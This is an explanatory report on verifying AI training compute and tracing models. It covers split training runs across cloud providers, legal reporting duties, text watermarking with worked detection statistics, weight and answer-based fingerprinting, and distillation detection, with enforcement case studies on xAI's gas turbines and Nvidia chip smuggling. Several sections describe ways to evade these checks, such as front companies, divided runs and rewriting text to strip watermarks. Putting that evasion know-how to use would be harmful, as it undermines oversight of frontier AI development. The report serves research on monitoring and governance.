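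Avellar and Grunewald rate these identity checks and the compute audits as "medium" in effectiveness, meaning a sophisticated buyer could still evade them. They rate comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as only "low", because a front company could have a plausible business. They based these ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

The compute audits also have little legal basis so far. As of July 2026, American export rules did not directly regulate cloud access to chips, although the Bureau of Industry and Security could add conditions to a chip exporter's licence. The audits would become more important if Congress passed the December defence bill's licensing rules for remote access.

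### Training runs divided among providers

A developer could try to stay below a reporting limit by splitting a training run among several cloud companies. If five companies each supplied two million H100-hours, each would calculate about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation, and none would see that the total was above 10²⁵ FLOP. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want cloud companies to share information about their customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

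Seferis and Fist designed a method for detecting divided training runs. It assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can support a frontier training run, that they know their customers' identities, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a central body. The method classifies a job as training if it exceeds thresholds for total compute, computing speed and bandwidth between machines, and as "potentially training" if it exceeds only one or two of them.

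The method then adds together a customer's suspicious jobs, including jobs that ran one after another and jobs that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If their combined compute or speed is too high, an inspector investigates. The compute threshold for a single job is much lower than the legal limit so that it catches the pieces of a divided run. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP for a legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

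Seferis and Fist set the speed threshold low enough that a developer who stayed below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model, by which time other models would have overtaken it. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over three years, the threshold would be about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation. Any customer using more than that would trigger an inspection, including one that only served a popular chatbot. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training. But most of those companies also run large inference services, so inspectors would learn little from an alarm except that the customer was large.

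The method would be more useful for linking smaller jobs, but it totals compute for each customer, so it depends on knowing when two customers are the same developer. If front companies got past the identity checks, a run split into consecutive jobs might look like unrelated work. Jobs running at the same time would be easier to connect, because they normally have to exchange model updates after every training step.

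In experiments that Seferis and Fist cite, developers used newer methods to train small models on four separate servers with about 500 times less data exchange than usual. Seferis and Fist think that even a thousandfold reduction would leave large, regular transfers in a frontier run. They acknowledge that their method would fail if developers could train the parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end. Nobody has shown that this works at the frontier, but if it did, a monitor might need evidence from the chips themselves.

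Seferis and Fist support their claim that detection is "likely feasible" with reasoning about each kind of evasion. They did not test the method on real or simulated jobs, so it has no measured detection rate or false-alarm rate. The public records of cloud workloads that other researchers have used to test classifiers do not represent frontier training. The method also does not cover developers that spread a run across small sites of their own, since no cloud company would have records of it.

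### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most direct reporting duty. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. It must also keep technical documentation of the compute used, training time and energy consumption, and provide it on request.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for supplying false information in response to a request. But the Act does not require routine audits of the compute figure. The Commission could confirm the number of weights by examining the model, but it would still rely on the developer's records for the amount of training data. A developer that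 falsely reported staying below 10²⁵ operations might never be investigated.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later rounds of training. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not require developers to publish their training compute or have an auditor check it, so they decide for themselves whether a model passes the threshold. Technology industry lobbying weakened the law before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

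New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It does not provide for routine audits of compute either.

Fixed thresholds also become less suitable as training methods improve. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 could match one that needed 10²⁶ in 2024, but the newer model would not be covered by the American laws.

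### Voluntary audits and embedded assessors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also promised to try to stop their AI tools from hacking into other systems. The reported commitments do not include access to compute records, and an auditor could test a model's behaviour without them.

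Some outside assessors now work inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organisations can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

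Neither arrangement is a compute audit. Assessors with this much access might see usage logs, but to audit compute they would also need the right to compare those logs with chip counts and bills. There is no public sign that either company has granted that right. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies already know how much compute they used to train each model and could publish the figures immediately. Publishing them would help researchers who now have to estimate compute use, but without an audit the figures would still be the companies' own claims.

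### Proposals for compulsory compute audits

A California bill would go much further. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large AI developers would have to publish monthly reports of how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and serving customers, and independent verifiers would check the reports. The bill would also limit the share of compute they could use for frontier research.

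According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill's limit would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators could compare the spending figure with a company's financial accounts. A developer that had already trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP could not avoid the limit by keeping its next run below that threshold. Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

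California lawmakers also want to put independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). A draft federal bill could block some of these plans by overriding state laws on AI model development for three years, but nobody had formally introduced it when Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reported on the proposals in December.

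## Experiments that trace models and their outputs to a developer

An outside monitor often lacks the billing records that show who rented a cluster. It may then need other evidence to find out which company uses a data centre, which model produced a text or image, or whether a developer built its model from someone else's. Solving one of these problems rarely solves the others.

### Who owns and uses a data centre

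Epoch AI's database lists the company that owns a site's chips separately from the AI developers that use them, and marks each name as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". Users are harder to identify than owners. When the database covered 96 sites, it listed a chip owner for 86 but a user for only 71.

Epoch AI's guide to the database does not define how much evidence each label requires, but the entries suggest a pattern. For the Stargate site in Abilene, which the companies involved have publicly announced, the database labels both Oracle as chip owner and OpenAI as user "confident". At Zhangbei, according to Globaia's copy of the data, Alibaba is labeled "confident" as owner but only "likely" as user, perhaps because it also rents computing power to other companies. For Google's site in Omaha, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user. That entry cites only a draft air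 permit describing the cooling towers, which does not show who uses the chips. The guess is reasonable because Google owns both the chips and DeepMind, but Google has many other uses for its chips.

Judging from these examples, "confident" labels seem to require a public statement, "likely" labels require a strong inference from ownership, and "speculative" labels require little more than a plausible connection. A monitor could use a "speculative" label to decide whom to ask about a site, but not to justify accusing anyone.

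Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much of it they use, because rental agreements are often secret. Epoch AI also often infers a site's chips from what the owner was buying, so a mistake about the owner can distort the estimate of computing power.

### How a text watermark works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running the model then picks one at random. A statistical watermark changes the source of this randomness so that each pick depends on a secret key and the few tokens before it. The text reads normally, but anyone with the key can check whether the picks match the key more often than they would by chance.

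In a simple version, the key divides the possible words into a favoured half and an unfavoured half, with a new division at each position in the text. The software then picks favoured words more often than it otherwise would. To test a text, the monitor uses the key to reconstruct the divisions and counts the favoured words. About half the words in an unmarked text should be favoured by chance. The monitor measures how far the count is above that:

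z = (favoured words − n ÷ 2) ÷ √(n ÷ 4)

Here n is the number of words, and √(n ÷ 4) is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in the count. In a text of 200 words, the monitor would expect 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If it counts 130, z is 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2. If each word in an unmarked text is like an independent coin toss, only about one such text in 75,000 would have a count that high.

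This is strong evidence about a single suspicious document but less reassuring for mass screening. A website that applied this threshold to ten million human-written 200-word posts a day would wrongly flag about 130 of them.

The pattern is easier to detect in longer texts. If 65% of the words are favoured, as in the example, z is only 2.1 for 50 words but 8.5 for 800. Editing makes the pattern harder to detect. If rewriting removed it from half of the 200 positions, the expected number of favoured words would fall from 130 to 115 and z would fall to 2.1. About one in 50 unmarked texts would score that high. With the same proportion of edits, the monitor would need a text of 800 words to get back to 4.2. Replacing one word can also disturb the test for the next few, because the set of favoured words at each of those positions depends on it.

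### Watermarks on commercial models

According to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, researchers published a similar method in 2023, and Google DeepMind has used its own version, SynthID, on text from its Gemini models since 2024. Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that it had adopted a version of SynthID for future Claude models. Raschka explains that this method uses the key to give candidate words random-looking scores, rather than dividing words into two halves, and that the software tends to pick words with better scores. The scores change with the preceding words, so the method does not consistently favor one synonym over another.

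Google served a watermarked version of Gemini to some users to test whether the watermark made its answers worse. It found no statistically significant difference in how often users gave answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. These tests did not measure detection, and Anthropic's announcement gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. Outsiders cannot tell how far to trust a positive result until a developer publishes these rates for its own system.

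Anthropic does describe how the watermark's strength depends on the text.

| Text | Effect on the watermark |
|---|---|
| Prose written by Claude | Easier to detect as the text gets longer |
| Claude's prose after light editing | Probably survives in part |
| Claude's prose with every word replaced | Disappears |
| A translation by Claude | Present, because Claude chose every word |
| A person's text that Claude proofread | May be too faint to detect |
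| Factual statements and computer code | Sparse, because few words are interchangeable |

A positive result means Claude was probably involved, but it cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A negative result does not show that a person wrote the text, since another company's model would use a different key or method.

The main weakness of watermarks for a monitor is that the developer holds the key needed to detect them. Anthropic planned to offer a detection service that would let others test a text without the key, but they would have to trust Anthropic's answer. Publishing the key would avoid this problem but let anyone produce text that appeared to come from Claude. Watermarks are also better at tracing the outputs of developers that follow the rules than at exposing those that don't, because a developer running a forbidden model would have no reason to mark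 its outputs.

Claude labels image files differently, by attaching a cryptographically signed note to the file's metadata. The note follows an open standard called C2PA, which camera makers also use, and any compatible program can read it without a secret key. The picture itself does not change, so a copy without the metadata has no label.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to watermark. The software that picks the words adds the watermark, and people who download the weights can use different software. A developer could try to train the watermark into the weights instead, but *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning often destroys such watermarks.

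### The EU's marking duty

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect them as artificial. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that the duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December. The maximum fines are the same as for the Act's reporting duties, with lower limits for small and medium-sized companies. National authorities handle most of the enforcement.

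The duty does not cover source code, very short sequences of characters, or outputs that only other machines will process. Tools that help with standard editing are also exempt. In June, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out ways to comply. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, had signed it by August. According to *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), the code's drafters set a threshold for short texts at 200 tokens, or about 150 words, after discussions with major providers.

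The law does little for attribution, because a mark only has to show that the content is artificial, not which developer's model produced it. It also leaves a gap for open-weight models. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the duty applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them. A company that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model must therefore mark the chatbot's answers. Another law firm, William Fry, notes that the Commission's guidelines encourage model developers to build in marking even when they have no formal duty to.

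### Comparing the weights of two models

A developer can build a model from someone else's by copying the weights and training them further, compressing them or merging them with those of another model. It can also use distillation, training its own model on the other model's outputs. This matters to a monitor of computing power because both methods can take far less compute than developing an equally capable model from scratch. If a capable model appears and nobody has declared a training run large enough to produce it, the developer may have a hidden cluster or may have built on another developer's model.

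A monitor with the weights of two models can look for signs of a common starting point. Training normally begins from random weights, so models trained separately should be no more alike than chance and similar training would make them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. The researchers make altered copies of the models, which should be interchangeable with the originals if the two models are unrelated. They then compare the similarity of the original pair with that of pairs that include altered copies. If the original pair is more similar than all of 999 altered pairs, the p-value is one in 1,000, meaning that unrelated models would produce such a result no more than once in 1,000 tests.

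The researchers applied their tests to all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The p-values are valid whatever data the models were trained on, so the tests should not flag two developers' models as related merely because both trained on the same web pages.

These exact p-values depend on assumptions about how the developers designed and trained the models. A developer could also rearrange a copied model's weights without changing its answers. The researchers therefore designed another test, which matches the internal activity of the two models. It can work even when the copy has been deliberately changed or the models have different architectures, and it can show which parts of a model were copied. It doesn't give exact p-values, although its scores behaved much like p-values in the experiments.

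Further training can make older tests unreliable. *SELF* (2025) compared Llama-2-7B with six fine-tuned versions of it. The paper's new method recognised all six, while the earlier HuRef missed some. Tests can also wrongly match unrelated models. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) trained descendants of a model and unrelated models on the same new text. Several existing methods mostly responded to the text's subject matter rather than to shared origin. The paper's own method identified the true descendants after further training on either children's stories or computer code.

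Pruning removes some of a model's weights so that it takes less computation to run. *AttnDiff* (2026) reported that heavy pruning made fingerprints based directly on the weights fail. The paper instead compared patterns of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates different parts of its input to one another. The similarity between the original and pruned models never fell below 0.9879, where 1 is a perfect match. This is promising for detection, but a high score is evidence of copying only if unrelated models score much lower.

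Developers can also put a fingerprint in a model before releasing it, for example by teaching it an unusual response to a secret prompt. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning on two public datasets. Pruning did more damage in *EverTracer* (2025), where the fingerprint's success rate fell below 30% under three of four types of pruning. A statistical score still separated positive from negative cases with an AUC above 0.74. The AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *EverTracer* considers 0.74 reliable, but the two groups' scores would still overlap substantially, so the score would be a poor basis for an accusation without further evidence.

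A deliberate fingerprint also works only if the original developer planned ahead. An outside monitor investigating a model already in use would usually have to look for natural similarities instead.

### Testing a model through its answers

Commercial developers rarely publish their best models' weights, so the monitor may have to rely on the answers a model gives, which researchers call black-box access. Many earlier tests compared the wording of answers or how the answers changed with the prompt, but both can change when a company fine-tunes a model or gives it new instructions.

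*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to avoid this problem, looking for unusual mistakes that models share. Two models that repeatedly choose the same wrong answers may well be related. Shared correct answers are little help, because most good models give them.

The researchers started with 3,000 questions from a public exam-style benchmark and looked for ones on which the original model chose the same wrong answer even when they reordered the options. They kept questions on which the model clearly preferred its wrong answer and an unrelated model usually did not choose that answer. They then asked the suspect model the best 40 questions four times each, rotating the four options so that each option appeared once in every position. The suspect model's score is the share of its answers that match the original model's.

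In one example, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions gave the same answer as the original to 39 of the 40 selected questions, while Qwen3-1.7B, a separate model from the same company, matched the original on only ten. With 40 random questions, the results were much closer, at 32 and 21 matches.

The main experiment covered 56 public models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion weights, including fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions. Of the 770 model pairs, 98 were related. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected 86 of the related pairs (87.8%), while the best of four rival methods detected 19.4%. In a separate test of 91 deployed versions with different instructions and settings, the new method's detection rate was 93.5%.

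Those figures overstate the method's advantage over older ones, because the original and suspect models often received prompts in different formats, which the older methods handled badly. When Zhang and colleagues used the same plain format for both models, their method detected 89.8% of related pairs and the best older method detected 81.6%.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of comparisons. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per pair, a monitor that compared an innocent developer's model with 14 possible originals would have about a 13% chance of finding at least one false match, assuming independent errors.

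The test needs the original model's probabilities for each answer, so that model's developer would normally have to cooperate. It needs only ordinary text answers from the suspect model, and a check takes about 38 seconds. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the suspect model's developer was not trying to evade the test. A determined developer might evade it because the questions came from a public benchmark. The researchers suggest using private questions to reduce this risk, and they warn against using a match as the only basis for an accusation.

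A match between two models does not show which came first. They may be related because one developer copied the other's model, or because both developers started from the same open-weight model. The monitor would need release dates, licences or development records to tell these cases apart.

### Detecting distillation

Distillation is harder to prove than weight copying, because the new model (the student) can start from its own random weights and have a different design from the original (the teacher). Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* that measuring how well a student predicted a teacher's text was unreliable on its own, since some teachers produce text that any model can predict easily.

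They therefore compared the student with an earlier version of itself:

Score = earlier version's average error on the teacher's text − student's average error on the same text

Suppose that between the two versions, the average error falls from 1.1 to 0.8 on one teacher's text and from 0.9 to 0.8 on another's. The student now predicts both texts equally well, but the first is the more likely teacher because its score is 0.3 and the other's is 0.1.

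To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned small student models on answers from three known teacher models and kept the 19 students that had improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. It also identified DeepSeek-R1, out of ten candidates, as the teacher of seven public models whose developers had openly used R1's outputs. For one small student, the method ranked the right teacher first after the student had trained on only 32 examples.

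Picking the most likely teacher from a list is easier than deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher. To decide that, Rawat and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest scores and looked for a threshold above which they could name the top-scoring candidate as the teacher. A threshold fitted to their own student models gave the right answer in 65 of 76 tests on those models, but in only 15 of 28 tests on the public models, which is about as good as chance.

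They then refitted the threshold in several ways and required the results from two sets of questions to indicate the same teacher. To measure false positives, they removed the real teacher from the list and checked whether the method identified one of the others as the teacher.

| Students tested | Real teacher detected | Wrong teacher accused |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, with a threshold fitted to other students of the same teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
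| Their own, with a threshold fitted only to students of other teachers | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Public models, with a threshold fitted to other students of DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The second row is the most worrying for a monitor, because a monitor may well face a teacher it has never tested, and in that situation the method identified the wrong teacher 26% of the time. The zeros do not establish that false accusations are rare, since seven tests without one are compatible with a true rate as high as 35%. The students in these tests had also all learned from some teacher, so the experiment did not measure how often the method would produce a false accusation against a developer that had not used distillation at all.

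The method's success depended heavily on the teacher. It detected all 12 students of the two teachers that write out their reasoning before answering, but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3, which does not. When the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the method no longer picked the right teacher for any of the public models. Many commercial developers keep their models' full reasoning secret, so outsiders would struggle to use this method in the disputes where it matters most. A developer could use its own records of the reasoning, but it would then be supplying the evidence for its own accusation.

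The method also needs a suitable earlier version of the student and the probabilities that both versions assign to each token, which commercial services do not always reveal. Giving the teacher unusual instructions during distillation reduced the accuracy of identifying the teacher from 100% to 50%, although adding examples of the student's own writing raised it to 75%.

Even a correct result can be hard to interpret, because many current models have learned from one another. A student may resemble two possible teachers because one of them was trained on the other's outputs. Rawat and colleagues applied the method to three prominent models of disputed or unknown origin, including DeepSeek-R1, but treated the results as preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has publicly accused a competitor of distillation, so independent replication would be especially valuable.

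The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) requires the student's weights and a list of possible teachers, but not the teachers' weights or the training data. Rawat and colleagues describe it as a method for image models, so its success might not carry over to language models.

A developer can also prepare its model's outputs so that copying leaves a clearer trace. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) used a stand-in for the unknown student to predict which word choices would be easiest to detect after training, then made the teacher favour those words. In tests on mathematics, dialogue and computer code, this made distillation easier to detect than earlier fingerprints did for the same loss of quality, even when the researchers did not know the student's architecture. Like a watermark, it only helps if the developer uses it before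 the copying starts.

AI companies mostly look for distillation by searching their own usage records for signs such as many accounts sending similar requests from connected internet addresses. These records can show that somebody collected a large number of outputs, and perhaps who did it, which a test of the finished model cannot. The records alone do not show that anyone used the outputs for training, so the two kinds of evidence are much stronger together. To combine them, an outside monitor would need the company to share its records.

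### When a model gives another model's name

A chatbot sometimes identifies itself as another company's model. This is weak evidence of distillation, because public web pages contain many conversations in which chatbots introduce themselves. A model could learn to use another chatbot's name from those pages even if its developer had never sent that chatbot a request.

The company offering the service may also have given the model hidden instructions about what to call itself, and a user can prompt a model to play a role. A screenshot of one answer usually doesn't show those instructions or the earlier prompt. A model that gives the right name may still be distilled or copied, since its developer can train it to use that name. A wrong name is a reason to run a provenance test, but it cannot replace one.

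### From a model to its user or its cluster

Even identifying a model with certainty would not show who had used it. Anthropic says that Claude's watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, organisation or conversation. To find the person behind a text, an investigator would need the provider's account records, which the provider might have deleted. If the model was open-weight, the person could have run it on a private computer, and no provider would have any records.

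Tracing a model to its developer would not show where the developer trained it. Weights have no built-in record of the building or chips that produced them, and a developer may train a model at one rented site and run it at several others. To connect the model with a cluster, the monitor would need checkpoints, workload logs or recorded network traffic. Similarly, the facility labels can show that OpenAI uses a data centre, but not which of its models it trained there.

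A fingerprint can point to the wrong developer. If somebody downloads an open-weight model and trains it further in a way that an agreement forbids, a provenance test may correctly identify the original model. But the company that made the model may have had no part in that training and may not know who did it.

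## Cases in which detection was followed by a remedy, and cases in which it was not

Detecting a violation and naming the party responsible changes nothing unless somebody with the authority to act does so. The best-documented examples so far come from air-pollution law, export controls and disputes between AI companies, not from limits on training. They still show how long a response takes, what the accused can say in reply, and whether the conduct stops.

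### Memphis: 35 turbines and a permit for 15

xAI started running its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis in June 2024, powering it partly with gas turbines parked outside. It had no air permit for them, and first applied for one about six months later, according to E&E News' *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*.

On 31 March 2025, a photographer flew over the site for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group of environmental lawyers. The images showed 35 turbines, more than twice the 15 that xAI wanted to license. The center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025) puts their combined capacity at 422 MW, about the same as a nearby public gas power station. An ordinary photograph cannot show whether a turbine is on, but the lawyers also released thermal images, which showed that xAI had been operating more than 30, according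 to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*.

The turbines were easy to link to xAI because the Memphis chamber of commerce had announced the project in June 2024 and xAI had applied for the permit itself.

The lawyers and local groups asked the Shelby County Health Department, which had the authority to act, to order the turbines off immediately and reject xAI's application, but on 2 July 2025 it granted a permit for 15 turbines. A satellite image from the previous day showed at least 24 still on the site, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025).

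The two sides disagreed about whether the turbines had ever needed a permit. Officials said an exemption let xAI run them for up to 364 days without one. Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the center, replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that xAI had exceeded 364 days anyway, as Sainz (2025) reported in *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis*. The county relied on a category called "nonroad engines", which usually covers equipment such as construction machinery, according to the NAACP, the civil rights organisation the lawyers represented. xAI said its temporary units complied with all applicable laws. After the county's decision, the company promised emissions controls that would make the site "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country", WREG reported.

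The NAACP and another group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed against the permit. On 15 December 2025, the county's air pollution board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal. xAI's lawyer told the board that the law on temporary turbines was "clear as mud". The health department's lawyer agreed that it was ambiguous, but said the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told the department that temporary turbines did not need permits. According to the Tri-State Defender, xAI's removal of the temporary turbines also counted in its favour. The appellants' lawyers complained that the board had never considered the legal merits.

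A month later, the EPA published a revised turbine rule. The NAACP quotes a passage in which the agency wrote that it had historically regulated even portable turbines "as stationary sources", not as nonroad engines. The statement seriously weakens the county's position, but it came too late to affect the board's vote.

An image from 19 October 2025 shows 12 turbines in Memphis. FAS takes this as proof that xAI changed its behaviour in response to complaints and was keeping to its legal allowance. The image supports the claim about the allowance as far as the number of turbines goes, but it cannot show how much they ran or what they emitted.

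The complaints may well have hastened the removal of the turbines, but this is hard to establish. By then the local utility was supplying more of xAI's power, so the company had less need for them.

FAS also writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, and that having 35 clearly violated it. The other records contradict this. E&E News reported that none of the turbines had a permit until July 2025, and that permit was for permanent turbines. The alleged violation was running any turbines without a permit, since xAI had no permitted number to exceed when the plane flew over.

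The flight led to a partial remedy. Fifteen turbines came under emissions limits and monitoring, and most of the rest were removed. But the county accepted the year of operation without a permit, although opponents had called for a fine.

### Southaven: the turbines multiply

While the number of turbines in Memphis fell, xAI was building a larger gas plant less than ten miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second data centre, Colossus 2. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) reconstructs the plant's growth from aerial photographs, satellite images and emails. The first three turbines arrived on 1 August 2025. An aerial photograph from 31 October shows 18, and a thermal image taken that day shows at least nine running.

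xAI had 12 turbines in Memphis and 18 in Southaven, only five fewer in total than the 35 the lawyers had photographed in March. The Southaven turbines alone had a capacity of 400.5 MW, nearly as much as the original 35. The counts do not show whether xAI moved the same machines across the state line, but a monitor that watched only the Memphis site would have recorded a large reduction when there was hardly any across the company as a whole.

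By 3 January 2026, Southaven had at least 27 turbines with a total capacity of 495 MW. Satellite images show that they were still there in February, March and April. The NAACP's lawyers challenged the idea that the plant was temporary, pointing out that the turbines stood on concrete pads, which cost more and last longer than gravel or timber mats, and that workers had installed at least ten transformers.

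The complaint relies on property and company records to identify the owner, because the images did not. MZX Tech, a wholly owned subsidiary of xAI, bought the land in July 2025. xAI's vice president of operations, Brent Mayo, had authority to sign MZX Tech's air-pollution documents, and he wrote to the state regulator that month about "our plans to build energy resources at our property". This evidence is much stronger than a guess based on who rents the nearby buildings, but it would have been hard to obtain from a company that was trying to hide.

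xAI was not hiding the turbines from the regulator. Its consultants emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality as the number grew, and on 11 December they announced the last nine of the 27 before these had arrived. The department had already told xAI that it would not need permits, because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Better detection would have made no difference to a regulator that knew the facts and saw no violation.

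The photographs mattered because the Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter, usually after 60 days' notice, unless the government is already diligently pursuing its own case. The NAACP gave notice on 13 February 2026 and sued on 14 April. It estimates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250 tons at which a new plant needs a federal construction permit. That threshold applies to potential emissions, which the NAACP estimated, rather than measured emissions. The federal definition of a stationary turbine also includes one mounted on a vehicle for portability.

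The lawsuit did not stop xAI from adding turbines at the plant. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* reports that xAI added six more after receiving the notice, for a total of 33. On 6 May, the NAACP asked the court to order xAI to stop running the turbines until it had permits and pollution controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). By June the plant had 57 turbines, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

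Counts of the turbines differ. *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, by the data company Cleanview, reports that satellite images the company commissioned showed nearly 60 turbines across the Memphis and Southaven sites, with a combined capacity of 1.5 gigawatts. If Memphis still had at least 12, this would leave fewer than 50 in Southaven. The two counts may come from different dates. By either count, the plant had grown well beyond the 27 turbines in the complaint.

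Mississippi's regulators, like those in Memphis, responded to unlicensed turbines by granting a permit. In March 2026 they unanimously approved 41 turbines for a permanent plant, despite opposition from hundreds of residents, the Mississippi Free Press reported. The NAACP appealed against that permit too, arguing that the state's own rules required xAI to pay for emissions reductions elsewhere because the area fails federal smog standards.

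### The federal government takes xAI's side

In June 2026, xAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that the turbines were mobile, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that lawsuits of this kind were unconstitutional. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, the US Department of Justice asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then have it dismissed permanently. Mississippi's governor and the Defense Department's chief AI officer also wanted the case dismissed.

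The government's argument rested partly on national security, citing the military's use of Grok, the chatbot that Colossus 2 powers. xAI made a similar argument to a federal appeals court, saying that the military relied on Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). A monitor of AI training should expect the same defence, since governments are most likely to consider the largest computing projects essential.

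The defence has not succeeded so far. On 19 October 2026, the district court ruled that the Justice Department could join the case but could not end it on its own, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the lawsuit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

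On 30 October, 15 months after the first turbines arrived, Judge Debra M. Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules. She accepted that the state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view that the turbines were exempt, but held that the court did not have to follow that view. The decision removed xAI's main defence, but it did not settle whether the company broke the law or order any turbine to shut down.

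Even if the NAACP wins completely, the fine might be small for xAI. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted one violation a day from 1 August 2025 to the October ruling, the total would be about $57 million, or about 0.6% of the estimated cost of Colossus 1. The court could count several violations a day, but an order to stop the turbines would probably matter much more to xAI than the fine. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* lists the fine and the order among the remedies the NAACP wants, along with the installation of the best available pollution controls.

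### Smuggled chips: a clear rule and a criminal penalty

American export law gives prosecutors a much clearer rule to enforce. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using false shipping papers to hide the contents and destination. Investigators found more than $50 million in payments that originated in China.

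At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips. If they were all H100s in one cluster running at 40% utilisation, they could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about eight weeks. A stock that size is worth finding. In this case, the evidence came from paperwork and bank transfers.

The owner's plea, about a year after the first shipments, settled who was responsible. Prosecutors charged two other men in related cases and alleged that members of the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. The authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. This was a more direct remedy than any in the turbine cases, because seized chips cannot be used to train a model.

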